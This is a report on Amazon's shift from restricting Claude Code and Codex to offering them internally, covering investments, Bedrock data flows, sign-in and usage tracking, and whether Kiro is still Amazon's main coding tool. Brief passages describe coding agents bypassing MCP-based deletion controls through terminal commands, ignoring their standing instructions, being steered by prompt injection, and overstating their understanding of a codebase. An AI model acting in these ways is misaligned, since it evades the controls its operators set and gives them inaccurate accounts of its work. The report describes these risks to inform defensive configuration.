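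A lot of money depended on customers' confidence. Amazon said in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude models on AWS. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their clouds, so a customer who doubted that Amazon believed in Claude Code could buy much the same models from either of them.

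The problem got worse on 28 April, when AWS started offering Codex to selected customers. Amazon had told its own engineers not to use Codex and is not known to have withdrawn that instruction. Salespeople could at least tell customers that Amazon's teams were able to apply for approval to use Claude Code, but for Codex they would have had to explain a "Do Not Use" label. Amazon also said in its announcement that day that Bedrock exists to let customers pick whichever model suits each job, which is hard to reconcile with steering its own engineers to one in-house tool.

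This explanation covers both products and fits the timing of the Codex decision. It doesn't explain as well why Amazon tolerated the same contradiction over Claude Code for at least five months. Amazon had tolerated this sort of embarrassment before, when its shops ran on Oracle's databases for years while AWS sold its own. No one has reported that a customer turned down Claude Code because of Amazon's internal rules. In the published messages, the engineers predicted that customers would ask about the rules but didn't say that any had.

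Amazon could also have exempted only the engineers who sold Bedrock from its rules. They could then have given better demonstrations, but this would not have answered the question about trust. A customer deciding whether to let Claude Code work on its payment system would want to know whether Amazon let the tool work on Amazon's own payment system.

### The arrival of Codex on Bedrock

Until the last week of April 2026, Amazon could not have offered Codex with OpenAI's leading models running on Bedrock. In November 2025, the only OpenAI models on Bedrock were open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, had rights that kept the others off the service. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) explains that Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023. The companies later dropped the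 exclusivity clause but kept the terms covering OpenAI's application programming interface, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

Those terms changed on 27 April, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now serve all its products on any cloud, although they would normally still appear first on Microsoft's. AWS opened its limited preview the next day. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) described it as the first time customers could use OpenAI's most advanced models through Bedrock. Haughwout wrote to Amazon's staff about a week later and gave 12 May as the date for Codex, exactly two weeks after the preview opened.

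The move to Bedrock also removed one possible objection to Codex. TechRepublic attributed Amazon's caution about outside tools mainly to security and compliance, because the company has to protect its own code and its customers' data. According to OpenAI (2026), Bedrock processes all the customer's data when Codex runs through it. Amazon's engineers could therefore use Codex without sending source code to a competitor's servers. Codex still runs commands on the engineer's computer, so any worry Amazon had about what it might do there would have remained.

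None of this explains why Amazon approved Claude Code, which already ran on Bedrock before the Kiro memo, as AWS's November guide shows. If Bedrock had been Amazon's only condition, Amazon could have approved Claude Code at any time during the restriction.

The decision on Codex may have led to the one on Claude Code. If Amazon had cleared Codex for everyone and left Claude Code behind an approval process, it would have treated OpenAI's agent better than that of Anthropic, a much older partner, a few months after 1,500 employees had asked for Claude Code. It would have had trouble justifying that to Anthropic or to its own staff. Haughwout announced both tools in the same note and under the same technical condition, which suggests that Amazon considered them together. This is an inference, but it would explain why a change in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was followed by wider access to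 an Anthropic product.

### Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon's financial ties to both AI companies grew greatly between the Kiro memo and the May note. In these deals, Amazon buys stakes in the companies, and they commit to spending large sums on its cloud.

| Date | Company | What Amazon agreed to invest | What the company agreed to spend on AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| By November 2025 | Anthropic | $8 billion | Amount not given in the later announcements |
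| 3 November 2025 | OpenAI | Nothing | $38 billion over seven years |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | $15 billion at first, then $35 billion if certain conditions were met | A further $100 billion over eight years |
| 20 April 2026 | Anthropic | $5 billion at once, then up to $20 billion | More than $100 billion over ten years |

The companies' own announcements support these figures. OpenAI (2025) described the November agreement as a $38 billion commitment to rent computing power, so Amazon was selling a service, not investing. In February Amazon announced that it "will invest $50 billion" in OpenAI, and OpenAI (2026) published almost the same text. Both companies added that $35 billion of this depended on conditions, so "up to $50 billion" was more accurate at the time.

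SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest up to $25B in Anthropic* (2026) dates the later Anthropic deal to 20 April. Amazon and Anthropic gave the same sums for it, although only Amazon mentioned that the last $20 billion depended on commercial milestones. Both also said that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years. The filings that EconoTimes examined in October put that commitment at no less than $110 billion through April 2036. They also show that Amazon had by then invested $18 billion in Anthropic, $5 billion more than the original $8 billion and April's first payment combined.

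Amazon's stake in Anthropic can't by itself explain why the company changed its policy in May, because Amazon held that stake throughout the restriction. It had invested the $8 billion before the Kiro memo, and Business Insider valued the resulting stake at more than $60 billion in February, when Amazon was still refusing to adopt Claude Code.

The stake has since proved even more valuable. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts it at 14.7% after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, or 23.8% if Amazon converted all its remaining notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Amazon bought those notes in 2023 and 2024 on terms equivalent to about $2.09 or $5.05 a share. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) puts the listing price at $83 a share. Most of Amazon's gain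 therefore comes from money it invested well before it restricted Claude Code.

The 2026 deals are a more plausible reason, but the timing does not match closely. Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI on 27 February and told staff they could have Codex more than two months later. The February deal offered Amazon's developers customised OpenAI models for building customer products, such as shopping assistants. In April, Amazon wrote that its developers could build with Claude models, which they could already do under the restriction. Neither announcement mentioned giving employees a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code.

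Use by Amazon's own staff would also have added little to the value of its stakes. If 50,000 engineers each used $200 worth of Claude a month through Claude Code, that would come to $120 million a year, about 0.4% of the $30 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in April. Some of that would only replace what Amazon was already spending on Claude through Kiro.

The OpenAI investment probably mattered indirectly, by helping to bring OpenAI's products to Bedrock. When Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, explained the investment in a CNBC interview, he mentioned having OpenAI's products in Bedrock, OpenAI's use of Amazon's Trainium chips, and the return he expected. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of an August Financial Times report, adds that Amazon agreed to pay the full $50 billion only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their contract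 in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the partnership. By the end of July Amazon had paid the full amount and held about 5% of OpenAI, even though OpenAI had met neither of the original conditions, a stock market listing or a major technical breakthrough.

The renegotiation made possible both Codex on Bedrock and the rest of Amazon's investment. Because both followed from it, the dates alone don't establish which mattered more to the people who wrote Amazon's rules on coding tools. The Bedrock requirement is the more direct explanation, because Haughwout made running on Bedrock a condition of using either tool.

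Amazon's relations with Anthropic were also less comfortable than the April announcement suggested. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had renegotiated part of its partnership with Amazon earlier in 2026 so that Amazon would pay more to use Anthropic's models in its products. Amazon was therefore considering OpenAI's models and its own Nova models as cheaper alternatives. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Puts the Squeeze on Snitch Amazon CEO* reports that the new token-based pricing would start in 2027 and names Kiro among the products that rely on Claude. Amazon denied that the changes would increase its costs.

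If the report is right, Amazon had a reason to make Codex available, because if staff liked it, Amazon would have an alternative to Claude and a stronger position in negotiations. The report also makes it less plausible that Amazon opened Claude Code to staff as a favour to Anthropic. But it isn't clear whether the new prices cover coding by Amazon's own staff or only the products it sells, or whether Haughwout's team considered them.

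### Fear of falling behind

Amazon may have decided that it could no longer keep its engineers from using tools that worked better. Some engineers had said in February that other tools did work better. Their criticism contradicted Amazon's reason for choosing Kiro, which was that it would make developers faster.

Amazon's leaders had also come to expect more of small teams using AI. Orosz, in the newsletter that reported the May change, wrote that the chief executives of Amazon and Meta both believed teams of five to ten developers did better work than teams of 50. A company that plans to work that way depends more on each engineer's tools. Competitors were trying Claude Code too. The Times of India reported in February that Microsoft had asked its engineers to test it alongside Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot.

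It's less obvious that Claude Code would have helped someone who already had Kiro much. One commenter on Slashdot's February post saw little reason for the fuss, since Kiro offered the same Claude models inside a familiar code editor. Another replied that Claude Code's advantage was its plugins and how much developers could adapt it to the way they worked. A third, who claimed to have worked at Amazon Games, recalled having to use the company's unfinished Lumberyard game engine instead of an established one, and challenged readers to name any game Amazon released in those years. The comments are anonymous, but the first two disagree about something that matters here. If the software around the model makes little difference, restricting Claude Code did Amazon little harm.

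The case is stronger for Codex, because it gave engineers different models as well as a different harness. Kiro did not offer OpenAI's models until July 2026. In May, if Claude could not solve a problem, an engineer could use Codex to try it with an OpenAI model. The preview on Bedrock included GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model.

There is no direct evidence that fear of falling behind drove the decision. Amazon has not published a comparison of Kiro with either outside tool, and no leaked document describes one. In February its spokesperson was still praising the gains from Kiro. If leaders had been seriously worried about productivity, they would also have had little reason to keep Claude Code behind an approval process until Codex was ready. They might have become worried only in the spring, as the tools improved and more companies adopted them. Amazon noted in April that more than four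 million people were using Codex every week. A change of mind in the spring would fit the dates, but so would several other explanations.

### What Amazon said in May

Amazon gave several reasons for offering the tools but did not explain why it ended the policy that had restricted them. Haughwout told staff that the tools would help them invent more for customers, but that would have been equally true in November, when Amazon told the same engineers that it did not plan to support additional outside tools.

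The spokesperson called the change "standardizing", which describes the new arrangement but not Amazon's reasons for it. Garman had used the same word about Kiro in December.

After Futurism published its article, a spokesperson said that Amazon had "long held" that there was no "one-size-fits-all approach" to how its teams innovate. The statement has some basis, since Amazon had always allowed some outside tools. But if Amazon already held this principle, it can't explain why the company changed course, and Amazon had not applied it to Codex in October.

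The same spokesperson came closest to giving a reason, saying that Amazon was making more tools available "now with both Claude Code and Codex running on AWS". This fits the sequence of events for Codex but doesn't explain the delay for Claude Code, because AWS had been telling customers how to run it on Bedrock since at least November.

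## How do the outside tools run on Amazon's own cloud?

Claude Code and Codex run on the engineer's own computer, and only the model runs on Bedrock. Each tool sends its prompts to AWS instead of to Anthropic or OpenAI, then acts on the answers locally. Under Bedrock's current terms, AWS doesn't pass prompts or answers to either company. What an agent can do to files or live systems depends on the permissions it has when it runs commands, and hosting the model on Bedrock doesn't limit this. AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI explain all this in detail for AWS customers, but Amazon has said little about how it configured the tools for its own staff.

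### One request, from laptop to Bedrock and back

Before its engineers can use Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, a company must get access to the Claude models in its AWS account and switch on a setting that points Claude Code at Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock*.

The engineer then has to sign in, a process that AWS's *Guidance for Claude Code with Amazon Bedrock* describes. A small program on the laptop contacts the company's identity provider, the service that checks employees' logins. Once the engineer has logged in, the provider returns a signed statement of who they are. The program passes this to AWS, which issues temporary credentials for a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. Claude Code uses those credentials to call Bedrock. The credentials can last up to 12 hours, so an engineer may need to sign in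 only once a day.

This role needs few permissions. In Anthropic's sample policy, it can run models, list the available ones and subscribe to them through AWS's marketplace. Someone who stole these credentials could run up a large bill, but couldn't use them to read the company's databases.

Claude Code then goes through the loop described earlier, sending each prompt to Bedrock over an encrypted connection. These prompts carry the test output and the contents of auth.ts to AWS, but Claude Code runs the tests and edits the file on the laptop.

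Bedrock may process these prompts in any of several AWS regions. Claude Code defaults to American regions for an account set to the United States and European ones for an account set to Europe, but in some other places the default is global. A company with rules about which countries its data may enter needs to check this setting.

### What stays on the machine and what AWS keeps

Files that the agent never opens stay on the laptop. Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript of every session there for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. If the agent reads a file with a password in it, the transcript may therefore contain a second copy of the password.

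Anthropic can't see the prompts inside Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each provider's models in dedicated accounts that the provider can't enter. Claude Code could still contact Anthropic from the user's laptop, but Anthropic turns off the program's usage metrics, error reports and bug reports by default for people on Bedrock.

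Claude Code still sends data to Anthropic in two cases. It sometimes asks the engineer to rate a session and sends Anthropic the rating. It may then ask to upload the transcript, and does so only if the engineer agrees. Before fetching a web page, it also sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check against a list of unsafe sites. The hostname usually reveals little, but one containing the name of an unannounced internal project could be sensitive. A company can switch off both the rating requests and the hostname check.

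How long AWS keeps prompts depends on the model. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use Anthropic's new Fable 5 model only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would store them for 30 days with human review. AWS had not required this for any earlier model on Bedrock.

AWS no longer shares the data. Instead, according to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review them. AWS keeps nothing from older Claude models such as Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's models, except the open-weight ones, AWS keeps only traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Eligible customers can ask for exemptions.

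When Haughwout wrote to Amazon's staff in early May, prompts to Claude on Bedrock therefore stayed within AWS. A month later, an Amazon engineer who used Fable 5 on the standard customer terms would have sent Amazon's source code to Anthropic. Amazon has not said whether it blocked the model or negotiated different terms. The current rules should trouble Amazon less than other customers, since any reviewer would work for another part of Amazon.

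A tool can be "on AWS" without keeping prompts there. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a separate product that uses AWS logins and billing but sends requests to Anthropic's service. Haughwout's condition was stricter than being "on AWS" because it specified Bedrock.

### How a company identifies users and tracks their use

The November 2025 AWS guide that HKU SPACE AI Hub reproduced compares several ways to sign in to Claude Code on Bedrock. Three of them show the main trade-offs:

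| Sign-in method | How long access lasts | Security risk | Record of who used the model | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock API key | 12 hours or long-term | High | None | Short tests |
| IAM Identity Center | Up to 12 hours | Low | Basic | Quick rollout of single sign-on |
| Direct identity-provider sign-in | Up to 12 hours | Low | Complete | Production |

An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request. Anyone with a copy can use it without a second login check, and engineers sometimes accidentally publish keys with their code. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* ranks API keys "least preferred".

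IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service, lets engineers use their ordinary company login and gives them credentials that expire. (IAM, or Identity and Access Management, is AWS's system of access rules.) The service solves most of the security problem but doesn't pass on the identity details that usage monitoring needs. With direct sign-in, the identity provider's signed statement remains available throughout the session, so the monitoring software can read the engineer's email address, department and team from it. Either method suits a company that only wants safe access, but a company that wants to know what each engineer spends has a good reason to set up direct sign-in.

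An engineer who forgot to remove a Bedrock API key after a trial could keep using it after the company had introduced proper sign-in. If Claude Code finds a Bedrock key in its settings, it uses that key and ignores the engineer's other AWS credentials. Codex also uses a Bedrock key ahead of other AWS credentials, according to OpenAI's *Configure Codex with Amazon Bedrock*.

The guide also recommends running all coding agents' inference in one AWS account, separate from the company's products. Bedrock caps how much each account can use a model, so agents that shared an account with a customer-facing chatbot could use up the account's allowance and slow the chatbot down.

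Companies can also set quotas for individual engineers. In the guide's example, a user has used 750,000 tokens of a monthly limit of one million. The hypothetical forty-round job described earlier would send almost twice that limit by itself, so a real limit would probably need to be much higher. AWS's system adds up use every 15 minutes and sends an alert when someone crosses a threshold, so an agent stuck in a loop could go well past the engineer's limit before anyone was alerted.

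Bedrock's basic metrics count requests and errors for a whole account. A company can also log each request with its full prompt and answer, which helps investigators but creates another store of source code to protect. Claude Code can report how many lines of code each engineer added or deleted, how often they accepted its suggestions and how many tokens they used. AWS's dashboard ranks the heaviest users by tokens, lines of code or session time. AWS's guide says high token use typically goes with high productivity, but gives no data. AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex* describes similar reports for Codex, covering tokens, response times, tool calls and approvals.

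According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud* (2026), customers previously had to create a cloud credential for each developer, push settings to every laptop and build separate tools to track spending. Anthropic's gateway, released on 29 June, is a server that a company runs on its own network between its engineers and Bedrock. The server holds the Bedrock credential, and engineers sign in to the server with their company login. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud* adds that administrators can give each group of staff different models and permissions, and that an employee who leaves loses access within an hour by default.

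The gateway can also cap spending by refusing further requests from an engineer who has passed the limit. However, all requests share one credential by default, and Anthropic warns that the AWS bill would then attribute everything to that credential rather than to individual engineers. Anthropic released the gateway about seven weeks after Amazon's rollout began, so Amazon must have started with some other arrangement unless it had early access.

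### How Codex differs from Claude Code on Bedrock

AWS's *OpenAI models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4–and Codex–now on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives 1 June as the date of Codex's general release on Bedrock, after April's limited preview. OpenAI had offered the terminal program, the desktop app and the VS Code extension since the preview began, so the version that Amazon promised its staff for 12 May could already run in all three.

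To connect Codex, an engineer or administrator edits a configuration file to name Bedrock as the provider and choose a model and an AWS region. Codex then sends its prompts to AWS's copy of OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock* states that OpenAI's own version "is not in the request path". OpenAI describes only the model requests there and doesn't discuss whether the Codex program sends the company usage statistics from the laptop.

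For Claude Code, Anthropic instead built support for Bedrock's own interface into the tool, although AWS now also offers an endpoint, called Mantle, that accepts requests in Anthropic's format. An engineer would hardly notice the difference, but would be more likely to notice the missing features, particularly in Codex.

Codex on Bedrock lacks OpenAI's cloud agents, image generation, voice input, the online plugin store and OpenAI's central tools for managing settings and policies. An employer that relied on those central tools would need another way to send its rules to each machine. Claude Code loses its built-in web search on Bedrock, and its browser version runs on Anthropic's machines, so using that version would break a rule that everything go through Bedrock.

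If Amazon applied its condition strictly, its staff got only the version of Codex that runs on their own computers. They could still run several agents at once, but couldn't send a job to OpenAI's servers to keep running after they closed their laptops.

### What limits an agent's actions

The role that lets Claude Code call Bedrock grants access only to models, but commands the agent runs can still use the engineer's other credentials. AWS warns customers in a post on its security blog: "You must assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements."

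A company might, for example, let an engineer delete any stored file because the engineer can recognise production data. An agent with the same permission, asked to clear out temporary files, could mistake production data for temporary data and delete thousands of files within seconds. An attacker could also hide instructions in something the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. In either case Bedrock would have worked as intended. Bedrock's Guardrails feature filters the content of prompts and answers but doesn't set permissions on the company's systems.

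AWS recommends that companies give agents a separate role with fewer permissions than the engineer's. A security team can also attach a permission boundary, which sets the most the role can do. If the role allows reading, writing and deleting but the boundary allows only reading and writing, the agent can't delete anything.

With Claude Code or Kiro, however, the engineer chooses which role the agent uses. An engineer might choose their ordinary role because the agent's role keeps blocking their work, and the boundary on the agent's role then doesn't apply. The company can put a boundary on the ordinary role too, but that would also restrict the engineer. Rules that cover a whole AWS account are harder to avoid because they apply whichever role the agent uses. The company could also give each developer an isolated account to experiment in, which Liam Greenamyre, a product manager at AWS,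 discusses in RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), an interview that AWS sponsored. An agent can then make mistakes without affecting anything that customers use.

### Telling an agent's actions from a person's

Greenamyre works on the Agent Toolkit for AWS, a free package for Claude Code, Codex, Kiro and other coding agents. He wants agents to have guardrails so that they don't "go off and do something crazy or destructive in your account". The toolkit includes instructions for common AWS jobs and a file of standing rules, but its most important part for security is the AWS MCP Server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. AWS says agents can use more than 300 of its services through the server.

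The server adds two labels, which AWS calls context keys, to each request it passes on. One shows that the request came through an MCP server that AWS runs, and the other identifies the server. An access rule can then block file deletions when the first label is present. The engineer can still delete a file directly, but the agent can't delete it through the server, even though both use the same role. AWS adds the labels itself, so the agent can't forge them. A company that runs its own MCP server has to add similar labels in its own code and protect that code from tampering.

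An agent can bypass the labels without forging them, because Claude Code and Codex can run commands in a terminal. A delete command run there goes to AWS without passing through the MCP server, so the request carries no label and the rule against deletion by agents doesn't apply. The toolkit includes standing instructions to use the server, but they are only text in the model's prompt, and the model can ignore them. AWS accepts this limit and advises companies to rely on narrow roles and account-wide rules for terminal commands, or to remove terminal access from agents that don't need it.

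According to AWS's own security blog, a company can govern commands run through a local terminal, because a role without permission to delete can't delete by any route. But the company loses an easy way to tell whether the agent or the engineer gave the command. AWS is less careful on the toolkit's product page, where it calls such commands "impossible to attribute, govern, or audit". Even to record requests that go through the server, a company must switch on an additional type of logging.

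### What is known about Amazon's own setup

Amazon says teams no longer have to set up the tools or plan capacity. That would fit the arrangement AWS recommends to customers, with a central account and shared quotas, but Amazon hasn't confirmed that it uses this arrangement. It also hasn't said how employees sign in, which models they can choose, whether it stores their prompts, or whether it uses the Agent Toolkit internally.

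The most important missing detail is which role the agents use when they run commands. Amazon has blamed excessive permissions for problems in its own systems, and the Bedrock condition would not prevent a repeat. An engineer who can change the checkout page could give Claude Code the same access, unless Amazon has restricted the agent separately.

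## Is Kiro still Amazon's main coding tool?

Kiro was Amazon's main coding tool in May 2026, according to the company, and it probably still was in June. Outsiders can't tell whether that has changed since, because Amazon has published no figures on how many of its staff use Claude Code or Codex. The two figures it has given for Kiro, 70% and 83%, date from before its engineers could choose freely among the three agents.

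### Where the 70% and the 83% come from

Amazon said that roughly 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro "at least once in January", according to Slashdot's summary of the Business Insider report. That figure includes engineers who tried Kiro once as well as those who used it every day. About 30% did not use it that month, although two senior vice presidents had recommended it in November. Some of them may have been on leave or in jobs that involve little coding.

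In May a spokesperson told Business Insider that 83% of engineers had adopted Kiro and that teams were "primarily using" it. Accounts of the statement don't give a period for the 83% or define adoption, which could mean anything from signing in once to using Kiro every week. Other sites then made the number sound stronger. Futurism, in a passage that Slashdot reproduced, wrote that 83% of engineers were "leaning on" Kiro, which suggests they would struggle without it.

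The two figures may not show any growth, because "adopted" could mean "has ever used". Out of every 1,000 engineers, 700 used Kiro in January. Another 130 might have tried it in the autumn and then stopped. By that definition, adoption would already have been 83% in January, and Kiro might have gained no new users by May.

### What an adoption figure leaves out

The table below separates four possible meanings of "engineers use Kiro." The 830 matches Amazon's figure under the loosest definition of adoption, and the other numbers are invented.

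| Measure | What it counts | Engineers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used | Engineers who have tried Kiro at least once | 830 |
| Used weekly | Engineers who used it in the past seven days | 600 |
| Main tool | Engineers who do most of their coding in it | 350 |
| Preferred tool | Engineers who would pick it if every agent were equally easy to get | 250 |

With these numbers, Amazon could truthfully announce 83% adoption while about two thirds of its engineers did most of their coding without Kiro. The real numbers could be much better for Kiro. If 750 engineers used it as their main tool, Amazon's announcement would be the same.

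"Primarily using" is a stronger claim, because it concerns the main tool, but the spokesperson gave no figure and was describing teams rather than individual engineers. If every team had five engineers working mainly in Kiro and three in Claude Code, the statement would be true of every team, even though three in eight engineers mainly used Claude Code.

Neither figure shows which agent engineers prefer. Until May, Kiro was the recommended agent and the easiest to get, so an engineer might have used it for those reasons alone. The spokesperson gave the 83% figure as Amazon was starting to lift its restrictions on Claude Code and Codex, so it is best treated as a baseline. To show what changed afterward, Amazon would have to publish the same measure for all three agents. The percentages could add up to more than 100, since many engineers use more than one agent. Kiro could have kept its 83%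 while just as many engineers took up Claude Code and moved most of their work there.

### Evidence from after the rollout

Amazon could probably produce such usage figures, because both outside tools have to run through Bedrock, where a company can record who uses which agent and how much. But Amazon has commercial reasons to keep them private. High Claude Code usage would make Kiro harder to sell, and low usage wouldn't help AWS sell Claude Code to its customers.

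The closest thing to direct evidence is a June comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The commenter, who claimed to work at AWS, said that staff had received Claude Code "very recently" and that most people were using Kiro, which seemed to be the "defacto standard". This agrees with what Amazon's spokesperson said in May, but it is one anonymous person's impression from only weeks after the rollout. Engineers who had spent months building up specs and standing instructions in Kiro were unlikely to switch all at once.

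Amazon's financial results don't show whether Kiro is still its main coding tool either. In its first-quarter report, Amazon (2026) said that the number of developers using Kiro had more than doubled since the previous quarter. In the next report, Amazon (2026) said that Kiro had "tripled in usage". Neither report separates Amazon's staff from its customers or gives the starting number. The second also reports usage instead of the number of developers, and usage can triple without any new users if existing users start running several agents at once.

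### What employees think of Kiro

Most of the published comments from Amazon's staff are critical. In the Guardian article *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026), Dina, a New York software developer, said that Kiro often made things up and produced flawed code. She then had to fix the code or start again, which felt like "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused". She said many of her colleagues also doubted that Kiro made them much faster.

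Bansal's article came out in March, before the rollout. In *Sloppenheimer*, published on 9 June by the technology site 404 Media, Maiberg (2026) reported that Amazon employees were mocking the company's AI tools in an internal Slack channel for memes. One meme shows an iceberg, nearly all of it under water, with Kiro announcing, "Confirmed I have the full picture". The joke is about a real weakness of coding agents, which can report that they understand a whole project after reading three of its 300 files, and sound just as confident as when they are correct.

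An employee told Maiberg that the channel "skews negative" because people go there to vent, but that opinions in it cover a "spectrum". The employee said typical posts include delight at getting Claude Code instead of Kiro and complaints about Kiro's limitations from its "earnest" users.

Some of the mockery had little to do with Kiro. The meme that gave the article its title shows the lead actor from the film *Oppenheimer* surrounded by the logos of Kiro, Claude Code and another agent, Meshclaw. Another employee said the first anti-AI memes appeared around the end of 2024, when managers began to force staff to adopt AI. Kiro came out more than six months later. Employees who resent being told to use AI would probably still resent it if Amazon replaced Kiro with Claude Code.

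Several memes referred to an internal leaderboard of Kiro use that Amazon had just closed. Amazon told 404 Media that the leaderboard had met its goal of motivating and teaching people to use AI tools. But employees said that colleagues had been giving Kiro needless tasks to raise their scores. If so, some of Kiro's recorded use at Amazon was not real work.

Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president in charge of AI agents, blames disappointing results mainly on how people use the tools. He told GeekWire that he used Kiro to rebuild a data-copying system that he and a colleague had spent four months writing by hand. For four nights he had to supervise every step. On the fifth he realised that he had given the agent no way to test its own output. After he wrote a proper spec and set up the tests, Kiro finished in about two hours.

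He and Dina could both be right. Kiro may work well after an expert has done the setup work and badly for a developer who has no time to do it. But any coding agent does better when it can run tests, so his story isn't evidence against the engineers who said in February that Claude Code was the better tool.

### Kiro after May

Amazon kept investing in Kiro. On 15 May, three days after staff were due to get Codex, AWS stopped accepting new customers for Amazon Q Developer, its older coding assistant. According to DevTools Review's *Amazon Q Developer vs Claude Code (2026)* (2026), AWS will end support for Q Developer in April 2027 and is directing new users to Kiro.

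AWS launched Kiro Crew, the largest addition to Kiro, on 4 August (SiliconANGLE, *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development*, 2026). Kiro Crew is an open-source program that runs several Kiro agents at once and lets them continue without supervision. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) says developers can use it to investigate incidents, sort support tickets, migrate code and watch pull requests, among other jobs. Garman said in December 2025 that an Amazon team had found its agents stopped whenever everyone was asleep, a problem Kiro Crew addresses. Amazon's staff had the program before the public did, and an AWS job advertisement describes the task as scaling it "from internal use to a public open-source audience".

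The Kiro team works this way itself. Its head of engineering, Kathy Kam, says in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that one of her engineers might run as many as 50 agents at a time. Much of the engineers' work is now deciding how to divide a job, because an agent left to itself tends to produce code that suits its own task and is "not great for everyone else". Kam sorts decisions about the product by how hard they are to reverse. Her team adds small extensions to Kiro Crew freely because it can easily remove them. It takes more care over Kiro's memory, which carries what an agent has learned from one session to the next, because the feature would be hard to withdraw once people rely on it.

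On 30 November, at the opening of re:Invent, AWS extended Kiro Crew from individuals to teams. *AWS Opens re:Invent 2026 With a Rebuilt Amplify* (Faisal, 2026) reports that shared Kiro Crews let a whole team work with the same agents. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) describes them as a workspace where agents learn from each other's mistakes. For example, if one engineer corrects an agent for using an outdated payment function, a colleague's agent should not repeat the error the next day.

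Shared memory could help Kiro keep its place inside Amazon. An engineer whose team shares a crew of Kiro agents would lose access to what those agents had learned by switching to Claude Code, and the agents would no longer learn from that engineer's corrections. Teams may therefore settle on one agent even though Amazon lets each person choose, and most teams already had Kiro.

AWS also announced Project C2, short for Code Confidence, which looks for rare bugs. The random test cases that Kiro generates from a spec can easily miss a fault that appears once in a million runs. C2 reads the code and its documentation to work out what the program is meant to do, then tries to prove mathematically that it always does it. When a proof fails, C2 writes a test to confirm the bug, rates how serious it is and suggests a fix.

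智东西's *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026), a Chinese report from the conference, says AWS used C2 to find nearly 800 reproducible bugs within a month in 22 widely used open-source databases and storage systems. Wheatley describes one bug that could have charged customers twice for the same payment. AWS had not written these projects with Kiro, so C2 should be just as useful to a team that writes its code with Claude Code or Codex.

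### Selling Kiro alongside its competitors

AWS earns money from its competitors' agents as well as its own. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* describes AWS as Anthropic's main partner for training models, a supplier of computing power to OpenAI, and increasingly a seller of its own agents. A bank that chooses Claude Code over Kiro still pays AWS for inference if it uses Claude Code on Bedrock, but AWS gets nothing if the bank buys it through Google's cloud. According to Amazon's results, customers spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter of 2026 than in all earlier quarters combined, so AWS probably has more to lose from driving customers off Bedrock than from letting them pass over Kiro. Its free Agent Toolkit works with Kiro, Claude Code and Codex.

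AWS has also changed how it uses Amazon's engineers in its sales pitch. In December 2025, Garman told customers that all of Amazon had standardised on Kiro. In June 2026, in Amazon's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, Sivasubramanian again cited Amazon teams as examples, several of which used Kiro, but concluded that "the workflow matters, not just the tool." He wrote that developers who see no gains are using "the right tools inside the wrong workflows". AWS can keep making this argument no matter how many of its engineers prefer Claude Code, but it is a weaker reason to buy Kiro because a customer could adopt the same workflow with another company's agent.

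The competition may also help Kiro's makers. Engineers who dislike Kiro can now stop using it, so a fall in use could alert the team to problems that the old restrictions might have hidden. Amazon also appears to want people with inside knowledge of a competitor's products. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon hires a Microsoft AI leader to help build its tools* that Amazon hired Pedram Rezaei, who had spent 20 years at Microsoft, in October to work on Kiro and the workplace assistant Quick.

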